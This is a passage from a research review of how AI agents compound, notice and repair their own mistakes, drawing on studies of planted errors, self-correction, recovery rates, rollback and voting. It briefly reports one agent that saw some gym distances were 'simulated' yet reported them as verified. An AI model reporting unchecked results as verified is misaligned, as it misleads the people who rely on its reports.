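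The 22.7-point rise is good evidence that unusual calls come in clusters, but only weak evidence that one mistake causes the next. Comparing successful and failed runs doesn't explain why one unusual call follows another. An agent that decides to search a website may need five calls to do it, and these count as five unusual calls even though the agent made only one decision, perhaps for a good reason. The rise was also almost as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7).

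Lee also found that when a tool had just failed, agents retried it about 47% of the time, in both successful and failed runs. This is a reason for caution about the failed runs that Sinha and colleagues examined, since repetition may be almost as common in successful runs.

### Copying, lost information and difficult tasks

When an agent makes one error after another, the simplest alternative to the idea that earlier errors cause later ones is that the task is hard. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) fitted a model to results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and estimated that an agent's error rate per step was 7.1 times higher after a failed attempt. If attempts were independent, the agent should have solved 98.6% of tasks within three tries, but it solved 81.2%.

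A mixture of easy and impossible tasks explains this equally well. If attempts are independent, a 98.6% success rate within three attempts implies a rate of about 76% on the first. If the agent can never solve 18.8% of the tasks and has a 93.5% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt, regardless of earlier failures, it would solve 75.9% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, which matches both numbers.

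Experiments that change the history while keeping the task the same avoid this problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) planted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in the context, chosen at random rather than taken from the model's own mistakes. Models often repeated these answers, and did so more as the number of turns with wrong answers grew. A model's baseline performance was not strongly related to how much the wrong answers affected it.

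A failed attempt might also do harm by crowding out useful information. The neutral turns in ALFWorld show that this accounts for only part of the harm. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that keeping a small programming model's own failed program in the context lowered its success rate by 6.1 points, while adding a similar amount of code from other tasks made no difference. The code from other tasks was correct, so the comparison doesn't show whether the failed program did harm because it was wrong or because it was an attempt at the same task. The drop disappeared in the largest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters.

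The best evidence that models copy their own mistakes comes from even smaller models. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how likely models were to repeat a failed tool call, using six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models had four possible calls to choose from, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% once the call and its error message were in the context.

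To see which part was responsible, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. The models still became much more likely to repeat the failed call, and this increase accounted for 83% of the total effect. The error message itself slightly raised the chance of a repeat for ordinary tool calls, perhaps because it named the tool again, and slightly lowered it when the models were repairing programs.

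Larger models in the same family copied failed calls less, whereas self-conditioning persisted in much larger models in the running-total experiment. The two experiments measure different things, however. Gumaan's measures exact repetition of a failed call. In the running total, the next correct answer is nearly always a different number, so a model that makes more mistakes has picked up something more general than a particular string of text.

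### Models released in 2026

There is little evidence on newer models, and most of it concerns sticking to a wrong answer rather than making new mistakes. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, with clues that contradicted their earlier answers. In turns where a clue contradicted an earlier answer, four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, repeated that answer 14.7% to 29.4% of the time, and the 14 open models did so 29% to 65% of the time.

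The stronger models were better at abandoning a wrong answer, but they still often failed to. GPT-5.4 switched to an answer that fitted the clues 53.8% of the time, and Grok-4.3 61.7%. A model may also repeat an answer because it has misunderstood the new clue, so these rates don't isolate the influence of the earlier answer.

A useful test for current agents would combine the two designs by planting a history with a chosen error rate in a realistic task. The small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on competition problems suggest that the effect would be weaker than in the 2025 experiments without reasoning. However, long agent runs contain far more old text than one or two wrong drafts, so the losses there could be larger.

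### Clearing the history

Removing mistakes from the context may limit the harm they cause. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3 12B by keeping only the most recent turns of the running-total task. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. This works because the model needs only the latest total from its history. An agent repairing a program needs more of its history, including which files it changed and which fixes it has tried.

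*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared keeping a model's earlier replies with giving it a fresh context. Three models each tried 48 tasks. In 34 cases the model succeeded only with the fresh context, and in five cases only with its earlier replies. The study used old models such as GPT-4o-mini, and the fresh context removed correct replies along with wrong ones.

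Deleting a failure can also restore the conditions that produced it. In Gumaan's test of a half-billion-parameter agent on 24 tasks, the agent always chose the most likely next token. When the software deleted each failed call, the agent made the same call again, and the share of failures that were exact repeats rose from 31% to 80%. In the ALFWorld experiment, other turns may have followed the deleted failures, in which case deleting them wouldn't have returned the agent to the same position. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens would also make an exact repeat less likely.

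Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong lowered the repeat rate to 16%, and blocking the agent from writing the same call again lowered it to 8%. Neither change raised the number of tasks completed. Instructing the agent not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition, but the agent completed 58% of tasks instead of 42%, for reasons Gumaan couldn't identify.

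Restarting has little direct support so far. Lee calculated that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but didn't test this. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) tested a fresh context on difficult programming tasks. The agent failed in different ways but no less often, succeeding in none of 20 attempts with a fresh context and one of 20 when it kept its context. Twenty attempts are too few to detect anything but a very large benefit.

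A model can also filter its context. Cheng and colleagues had models keep only the steps in a wrong draft that seemed correct and useful. On difficult science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% without a draft, 34.2% with a wrong one and 58.4% with the filtered version. On a code-reasoning test, filtering recovered less than half of the loss caused by the wrong draft. They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error, which helped it with wrong drafts but made it worse at using correct ones.

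An agent's mistake, however, may also exist outside its context. The running-total task had no outside environment, so its planted histories couldn't separate the record of a mistake from its real consequences. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varies the two separately and reaches the conclusion in its title. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, for example, removing that action from its history doesn't bring the file back, and the agent no longer has a record of why the file is missing. Before removing a failed action from the history, the software therefore has to repair the action's effects or make sure the agent still has a record of them.

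## Whether models notice and repair their mistakes

To recover from a mistake, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error, correct it and remove its consequences. Each of these steps can fail on its own. Deleting the mistake from an agent's history isn't enough. Suppose an agent preparing an invoice for 16 boxes at $5 each calculates 5 × 16 = 96 instead of 80, adds $20 for shipping and emails the customer a bill for $116. Deleting the calculation from its history would leave the customer with the wrong bill.

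| Part that fails | What happens |
|---|---|
| Detection | The agent never doubts the $116 |
| Location | The agent sees that the total is too high but blames the shipping charge |
| Correction | The agent finds the line 5 × 16 = 96 but changes it to 90 |
| Removing consequences | The agent changes the line to 80, but the customer still has the bill for $116 |

The agent may also get the right total without detecting an error, if it happens to redo the whole invoice. In this section, a step is one line of reasoning, one agent action or, in the final example, one move in a puzzle.

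What prompts the repair also matters. The agent may reread the invoice and judge for itself whether it is right, or the customer may complain. With outside feedback, such as this complaint or a failed test in programming, the agent doesn't have to detect the error itself, and the feedback sometimes shows where the error is.

### Reviewing an answer without feedback

Much of the skepticism about self-correction goes back to Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer questions, then review their responses and answer again, up to twice. In one version, the models relied only on their own judgment, which the researchers call intrinsic self-correction. In the other, software compared each answer with the correct one and asked for a revision only if the model's answer was wrong.

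| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews, no feedback | Revising wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

A review can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, b the chance that a review spoils a right answer and f the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Accuracy after the review is

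A × (1 − b) + (1 − A) × f

which is the same equation as for the chain that can recover. The review helps only if f / b is greater than A / (1 − A). For GPT-4 on GSM8K, f would have to be more than 21 times b, because the model has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil.

The size of the decline depends on the model and the prompt. GPT-4 answered only 200 GSM8K questions, so its decline amounts to 13 fewer correct answers. Reviewing made little difference to GPT-4 Turbo, which ended within three questions of its starting score with three review prompts.

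The gains with feedback also look better than they are. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would fix half its wrong answers in two rounds. Such guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues also had several copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's answers. With nine responses per question, this method answered 83.0% of GSM8K questions correctly, while taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2% right.

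### Finding the error

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* that models generally struggled to find the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning, but could often correct it once they were told where it was.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the location test with reasoning models. The table shows how often each model found the first wrong step.

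| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |

OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, did far better than GPT-4, but the two models differ in many ways. The two versions of Qwen3-30B are more comparable. The reasoning version was much better at three of the tasks but hardly better at arithmetic and shuffled objects, where the non-reasoning version already did better than GPT-4. But *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution, even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

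Models that detect more of their errors don't always correct more of them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its answers as wrong but fixed only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10% but fixed 29%, presumably by solving the problems again. However, Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5 may have scored high because it tends to call answers wrong even when they are right.

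Li also asked each model to guess where the error was, then gave it that guess as a hint. GPT-3.5 and Claude fixed about half as many errors with the hint as without it, which suggests that looking in the wrong place is worse than having no hint. DeepSeek, the third model, fixed 8 of 30 errors with the hint and 5 without it, which contradicts Li's conclusion that hints hurt all three models.

### Whose mistake it appears to be

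Some models fix an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in both places and measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (share fixed in the model's own answer / share fixed in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that fixed 80% of the errors in users' messages would fix only 28% of the same errors in its own answers.

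The two conditions also differ in whether the model keeps writing, since it begins a new reply after a user's error but may just stop after its own. Adding "Wait" to the end of the model's answer makes it continue, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning collections examined, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "however" that mark a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

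This blind spot probably matters less for the errors that models actually make. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may not have known enough to recognize the rest.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put false claims such as 5 × 16 = 96 in different parts of a model's context and asked the model to check its work. Llama 3.3 70B pointed out the error in none of 30 math problems when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, but in 87% when the researchers repeated the claim in a block marked as the system's memory. Repetition alone can't explain the increase, because repeating the claim as a tool's output raised the figure to only 3%.

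These figures count only explicit objections. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong one, so the new label didn't improve final accuracy. It did make errors more visible, which is useful to a person supervising an agent.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models often write "Wait" unprompted. To test how well this works, von Recum and colleagues collected the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine had solved. They altered the reasoning at one of five points, for example by adding a false step, and had the model that wrote it continue from there eight times.

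In most conditions, the models still reached the right answer in a majority of continuations for nearly every problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five false steps separated by some of their own reasoning. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered much less often. In one comparison, it recovered on 65% of problems, while QwQ-32B recovered on 99%.

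Recovering from a false step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models and almost five times as long in the ninth. Right after the alteration, a larger share of the models' sentences expressed doubt, and the share returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers instead paraphrased the reasoning in a more confident style, without changing its content, the models expressed less doubt and gave fewer right answers.

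These conditions favor recovery, because every problem was within the models' ability and another model had written the false steps. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a small change to a correct first step substantially lowered a reasoning model's final accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues also found that early changes did more harm than late ones. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a complete but wrong solution to a difficult problem misled even strong reasoning models. Models seem to recover best from a single error in a problem they can otherwise solve.

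*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why reinforcement learning could help in a simplified task of finding a path through a graph. A model trained only on shortest paths gets no examples of leaving a dead end, so it may not learn to turn back, and its search can take exponentially long. Reinforcement learning lets the model run into dead ends during training and rewards it for getting out.

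The training may teach a model when to backtrack rather than to backtrack more often. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left the total amount of backtracking almost unchanged but shifted it toward problems the model could solve. Training on written solutions cut backtracking by about 40%. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes researchers add to the training text are a poor substitute for the model's own. Tsui did reduce the blind spot by 76.0% by training on 5,306 examples of corrections, but measured the reduction on planted errors.

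*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still states that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside feedback. That is a sensible default for a model reviewing a finished answer, but it is too pessimistic about a reasoning model that catches a mistake while still working on the problem.

### How often agents recover

Agents usually get some feedback, since each action produces a new screen or a tool's output. In what Duan and colleagues call self-recovery, the agent therefore gets no outside help but can still use new information from its environment. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 986 runs of desktop and browser tasks by agents built on three models, and 273 web runs by an agent using GPT-5.

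Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. For each error, the annotators defined what counted as recovery, such as reaching the right page. They marked the error as recovered at the first step where the record met that criterion.

| Agent's model | Runs | Errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
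| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5, web tasks | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

By these counts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left about 1.05 errors per run unrepaired and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about 0.35, a third as many. The newer model made roughly half as many errors per run and failed to repair 34% of them, compared with 54% for the older model. Making fewer errors contributed slightly more to the improvement than repairing a larger share of them.

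When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one recovery took 78 steps. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators found no sign that the agent had recognized the error. For example, one agent kept switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then bought the right product.

As we saw earlier, agents completed 60.0% of tasks after repairing every error, but only 18.0% after repairing some and 20.6% after repairing none. Partial repair may still help, because the partly repaired runs probably went worse to begin with. A run needs at least two errors to count as partly repaired, while a run with no repairs may have just one.

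Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from repairing an error. After one recovery, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. However, the first group contains only error types that the agent had already fixed once, and these may just be easier to fix.

### Why recovery rates differ

In *ReflectPO*'s preliminary study, Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.74% of its wrong steps, while the models in ReInBench recovered from 52% of their errors. Part of the gap must come from model size, since Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the models in ReInBench. The two studies also count errors differently.

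ReInBench counts repeated failed attempts at the same thing as one error, while *ReflectPO* counts each wrong step. Suppose an agent types into the wrong field and fixes it at once, then makes a second mistake and repeats it eight times without fixing it. Its recovery rate is 50% by ReInBench's count (one of two errors) and 10% by *ReflectPO*'s (one of ten wrong steps).

Some definitions count even more of what follows a mistake as wrong. In Fan, Ye and colleagues' *AgentProcessBench* (2026), annotators labeled 8,509 steps by tool-using agents. Once an agent made a mistake, they marked every dependent step as wrong until the agent explicitly corrected the mistake or moved to an unrelated subtask. An agent that corrects its mistakes quickly will appear to make fewer of them under this rule. In customer-service tasks, 48.0% of steps were marked wrong in failed runs, compared with 8.0% in successful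 ones.

Measured repair rates also depend on which runs a study includes. In ReInBench, agents repaired an average of 71.9% of the errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. A study of only the unsuccessful runs would find about half the repair rate of a study of only the successful ones.

Similar recovery rates per step can also accompany very different recovery rates per run. On the two benchmarks in *ReflectPO*, Qwen3-8B recovered from 19.2% and 17.5% of wrong steps, respectively. It repaired every error in 18.0% of the runs with errors on the first benchmark but only 3.4% on the second, where wrong steps were much more common. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, judged all of these steps, so the figures also depend on how well it recognized errors and repairs.

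Finally, some environments make mistakes easier to see, for agents and annotators alike. A desktop agent that opens the wrong program gets a screenshot of it, but an agent that breaks a company's refund policy may get no error message. ReInBench's web runs came without the original screenshots, so annotators may have been unable to confirm some recoveries, which could explain part of GPT-5's low recovery rate.

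### Returning to a checkpoint

An agent that has found and corrected its mistake may still be unable to undo the damage. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a program for reading astronomical images and then catalog a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately broken, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which replaced the six files with valid images. The agent later made new broken files, which the program correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals, so the task failed.

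AgentRewind lets an agent go back to a point before such a mistake:

1. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the software saves its context and the state of the files in its workspace.
2. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it can ask to go back. The software then shows it a list of saved points, with a summary of what happened after each.
3. The agent chooses a point and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which setting destroys files.
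4. The software restores the files and the context from that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

In the astronomy task, the agent returned to the point just before it created the catalog. This restored the original six files and kept its repairs to the program, and the agent then finished the task with the right setting. Restarting from the beginning also restored the files but discarded the repairs, and none of 26 restarts succeeded.

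Zhuang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks. Each time the agent submitted its work, a program returned the first unmet requirement.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No going back | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |

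Restoring the context without the files was worse than not going back at all. The agent then continues as if it had never changed the files, though the changes are still there. This agrees with the earlier finding that cleaning an agent's history hurts when the error remains in its environment. The notes are also essential, probably because an agent without them tends to repeat its mistake.

In a more direct test of recovery, the researchers took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and continued each one from the same point, both with and without the option to go back. The agents recovered 15 runs with that option and 4 without it.

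The benefit may be smaller on other tasks. The same team built the 82 tasks, which often involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On an existing benchmark, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agents also had a reliable program that detected errors, so AgentRewind mainly helps undo the consequences of errors rather than detect them. It can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as the emailed invoice.

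### A million steps with voting

Voting can stop an error before later steps depend on it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves, and their system made every one correctly.

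The system uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The software discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, and keeps sampling replies until one answer has three more votes than any other. It then passes the winning position to the next call. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training.

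The effect of voting is easiest to calculate for a simple majority. Suppose each sample has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others, and all the wrong samples agree, which is the worst case. A majority of three is wrong if two or three samples are wrong, which has a probability of

3e² × (1 − e) + e³

With e = 1%, this is about 0.03%, so voting reduces the error rate by a factor of more than 30. The middle column of the table shows the expected number of errors in a million steps.

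The last column adds shared errors. It assumes that 100 of the million steps are confusing enough that the model gets each one wrong 60% of the time.

| Samples per step | Errors per million steps, independent | With 100 confusing steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,059 |
| 3 | 298 | 363 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 78 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 71 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 73 |

The confusing steps hardly change the average error rate of a single sample, but they limit how much voting can reduce errors, because on those steps more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting over nine samples gives a 99% chance of a flawless run if errors are independent, but practically no chance if just 100 steps are confusing.

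Meyerson and colleagues' rule, which requires a lead of d votes, is more efficient because it takes extra samples only when the votes are close. With two competing answers, the chance that the wrong one wins is

eᵈ / (eᵈ + (1 − e)ᵈ)

With e = 0.1% and d = 3, this is about one in a billion, and most steps need only three samples. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs slightly more votes per step.

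Voting depends on the steps being small. If each vote covered 1,000 moves, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would get all of them right only 37% of the time, and its wrong attempts would rarely match one another.

Errors in the puzzle were mostly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model never made an error on the same position both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, particularly when the software accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced the shared errors.

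One move needed 18 votes. The model kept reading a list of disks from the wrong end, mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, and so chose an illegal move. In the sample replies for this step, the model gave the same illegal move in two wrong answers but wrote the resulting position differently in each, so the software counted them as separate answers. If the model had written the position the same way every time, the illegal move might have won the vote.

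Few tasks split up as neatly as this puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy, the current position contained everything the model needed, and each move had one right answer. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, the model had to divide up the problem itself, and voting was used both to choose the split and to check the results. The system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of six-digit ones. In a biography, voting would remove details that vary from sample to sample, but not a false date that the model has learned and repeats every time.

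## How false beliefs travel through an agent's run

An agent decides what to do next based on what is treated as true in its context, such as which folder it is in or whether a colleague has read its message. If one of these beliefs is false, the agent can do everything else correctly and still fail. In this section, a belief is any statement that an agent treats as settled in its own text, and a step is one turn by one agent.

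### A misread message and a misplaced folder

In one failed run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent using Google's Gemini had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` and set rules for who could use it. The agent first tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, but it wasn't installed on the computer.

| Step | Action and reply | What the agent then took as true |
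|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create `/srv/shared` with `sudo`. Reply: `sudo` not found. | It has no administrator rights |
| 2 | Create `/srv/shared` without `sudo` and, if that works, add a user group with `sudo`. Reply: `sudo` not found. | It can't create `/srv/shared` |
| 3–4 | Try the same at `/tmp/srv/shared`. Reply: `sudo` not found. | It can't create folders in `/srv` or `/tmp` |
| 5–10 | Build the folder in its own home directory and set the rules. | It has set up the shared folder |
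| Last | Check the rules. Reply: all set, for a folder under `/root`. | |

The first reply meant only that a program was missing, but the agent read it as a refusal. The agent restated this belief more broadly each time, then acted on it by putting the folder somewhere else.

The reply at step 2 already contradicted the belief. The agent had joined its two commands with `&&`, which makes the computer run the second command only if the first succeeds, so an error from the second command meant that `/srv/shared` now existed. The `/root` in the last reply was another clue. It is the administrator's home directory, so the agent had evidently had full rights all along. But the agent was checking the access rules, which were correct.

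From step 5 on, nearly everything the agent did would have been correct if the agent had been in the right folder. Counting errors per step would make the agent appear to be improving, even though the run was failing.

A false belief can also start without any message to misread. In another run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository left it in the same folder and printed nothing. The agent took the lack of output to mean the command had worked, wrote every page in the wrong folder, and got its first error message 21 steps after the mistake, at step 23.

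### How early the mistake comes

Both of these mistakes happened at step 2, and early mistakes are typical of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues found that the median decisive error comes at about step 7, while the median failed run lasts 27 steps. Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner", traced the earliest fault that led to failure in 95 failed runs of systems with several cooperating agents. In the 88 runs with reported positions, the median fault came 18% of the way through the run. The wrong result appeared after a further 67% of the run.

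However, 59 of those 88 runs came from a system whose median run has only nine steps. The point 18% of the way through a nine-step run is about the second step, so "early" often means the opening plan or the first message to the team. In ten runs, the agent managing the team passed on a garbled or different task, so the other agents never saw the real question.

These figures don't show that the first steps are riskier than later ones. About two-thirds of Zhao and colleagues' runs failed. If every run had 27 steps, a constant risk of about 4% per step would produce that failure rate and put the median decisive error at about step 10. The real median is slightly earlier, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain the difference, because agents would go wrong sooner on the hard ones.

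A mistake's position as a percentage of the run also depends on what the agent does afterward. A mistake at step 7 comes halfway through the run if the agent gives up at step 14, but only 10% of the way through if it continues to step 70. Agents often keep going. Only 18% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied stopped soon after the point of no recovery. In another 24%, the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem, and these runs continued for a median of 21 more steps.

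The mistake that people notice may also come after the one that caused the failure. Human annotators had already marked a decisive step in each of the 88 runs. Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure earlier in 37 runs, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. They placed it later in 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the marked mistake and then failed because of another.

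### New mistakes and inherited ones

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate new mistakes from the consequences of old ones. They collected 2,518 runs of programming, computer-use and science agents, and classified 6,967 mistakes from the programming and computer-use runs. The share of mistakes that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were mostly consequences of earlier mistakes, while about 70% of the mistakes in reasoning were new.

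We would expect this pattern if false beliefs persist. But a language model decided which mistakes were new, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. A later mistake also has more mistakes before it that a judge could name as its cause, and this alone could produce some of the shift.

The researchers also compared neighboring steps, using labels that people had checked.

| | Programming | Computer use |
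|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average length of a series of wrong steps | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The last row is calculated from the row above it, assuming that only the previous step matters. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next far more likely. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it pools easy and hard tasks and an agent that tries one bad idea three times makes three wrong steps in a row.

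After about two wrong steps, the agent usually returns to steps that count as correct, but the run may still fail. The annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, so a sensible step based on a false belief can count as correct. A false belief can therefore cause a run to fail without raising the per-step error rate for long.

Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent when the last step looks correct, which was true of 84.1% of failed programming and computer-use runs. A high share is unsurprising because most steps are correct. The rates in the table imply that in the long run about 95% of programming steps and 89% of computer-use steps would be correct.

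Rahman and colleagues found that in about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

### Evidence that agents don't use

In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied (72%), something in the record contradicted the false belief before the failure became visible. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the mistake happened. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Together, these two groups make up 88% of the 68 runs. For example, one agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that they were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

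Noticing a problem didn't necessarily help. One system keeps a progress log that can detect when its agents are stuck in a loop. When it detected a loop, the system made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind the loop, and the loop came back in another form. None of the responses in the 95 runs fully removed the false belief or its effects.

These results have two large limitations. The first is that Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated each run only once, and nobody measured how often it agreed with human annotators about the evidence. Models have trouble finding where a run went wrong. When Rahman and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find the first mistake, it chose the exact step in 7% of failed programming runs and 25% of failed computer-use runs. Wang and colleagues' annotator came within one step of the human label in 59% of runs, but most of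 its runs were much shorter, and it was told that all of them had failed.

The other limitation is that the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent notices contradicting evidence and corrects its belief, the run may well succeed and so be excluded. This selection accounts for some of the 88% and also helps explain why no response fully repaired the damage.

In one of the source collections, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 longer runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so the false belief didn't produce that answer.

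Zhao and colleagues found visible signs of error about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one of these signs in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones, which supports the idea that using the evidence matters more than having it. However, they counted only responses made before recovery became impossible. In failed runs, the first visible sign typically came after that point, so many of these agents had little chance to respond in time.

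Their analysis of causes, in which people checked and finalized every label, supports this. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it, or didn't check. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an untested assumption, as in the run with the missing `sudo`. Lack of knowledge accounted for 24.0%.

Signs of failure that look obvious afterward can be hard to recognize in time. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read the beginnings of runs, without knowing the outcome, and judge whether each had already passed the point of no recovery. The model identified 18.2% of the cases that had passed it. Giving it the task's requirements raised this to 28.8%, because some mistakes are recognizable only if the reader knows what the agent was supposed to do. The model warned of failure before the point of no recovery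 in fewer than 9% of failures.

### Plans, searches and summaries in research agents

Deep research agents, which search the web and write a report, repeat a cycle of planning, searching and summarizing. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked each part of this cycle in six systems. They reconstructed the runs from what each product shows its users, then used a language model to split the plans into individual actions and the summaries into individual claims.

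- **Summaries.** The checking program looks for passages that support each claim. If the source cited in the final report doesn't support a claim, it searches everything else the agent retrieved. Support elsewhere means the citation is wrong, and no support at all means the agent made the claim up.
- **Plans.** A language model compares each planned action with the user's question, the earlier actions and the earlier findings. It marks actions that depart from the question or build on a made-up claim, and the program lists any of the user's conditions that no action addressed.
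- **Searches.** The program groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance. An agent gets a worse score if it ignores a large, relevant group while using less relevant ones.

The claim checker was right on 95.2% of claims in one standard test and 87.3% in another. Two people reviewed the method on 20 runs and found disagreements in about 4% of items by the third round. That 4% is probably too low, because the researchers had used the same 20 runs to improve the instructions.

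In each system, 22% to 32% of claims were made up or cited the wrong source. But in the five systems whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier made-up claim. By this measure, false claims rarely affect what the agent does next.

Zhan and colleagues nevertheless describe a "domino effect", based on a broader search for links between errors. They count two errors as linked if a planned action builds on a made-up claim, or if a later false claim follows logically from an earlier one. A small language model trained to recognize logical implication detects the second kind of link. They then trace each chain back to its source, which they could do for only three systems because the others didn't show enough of their intermediate work.

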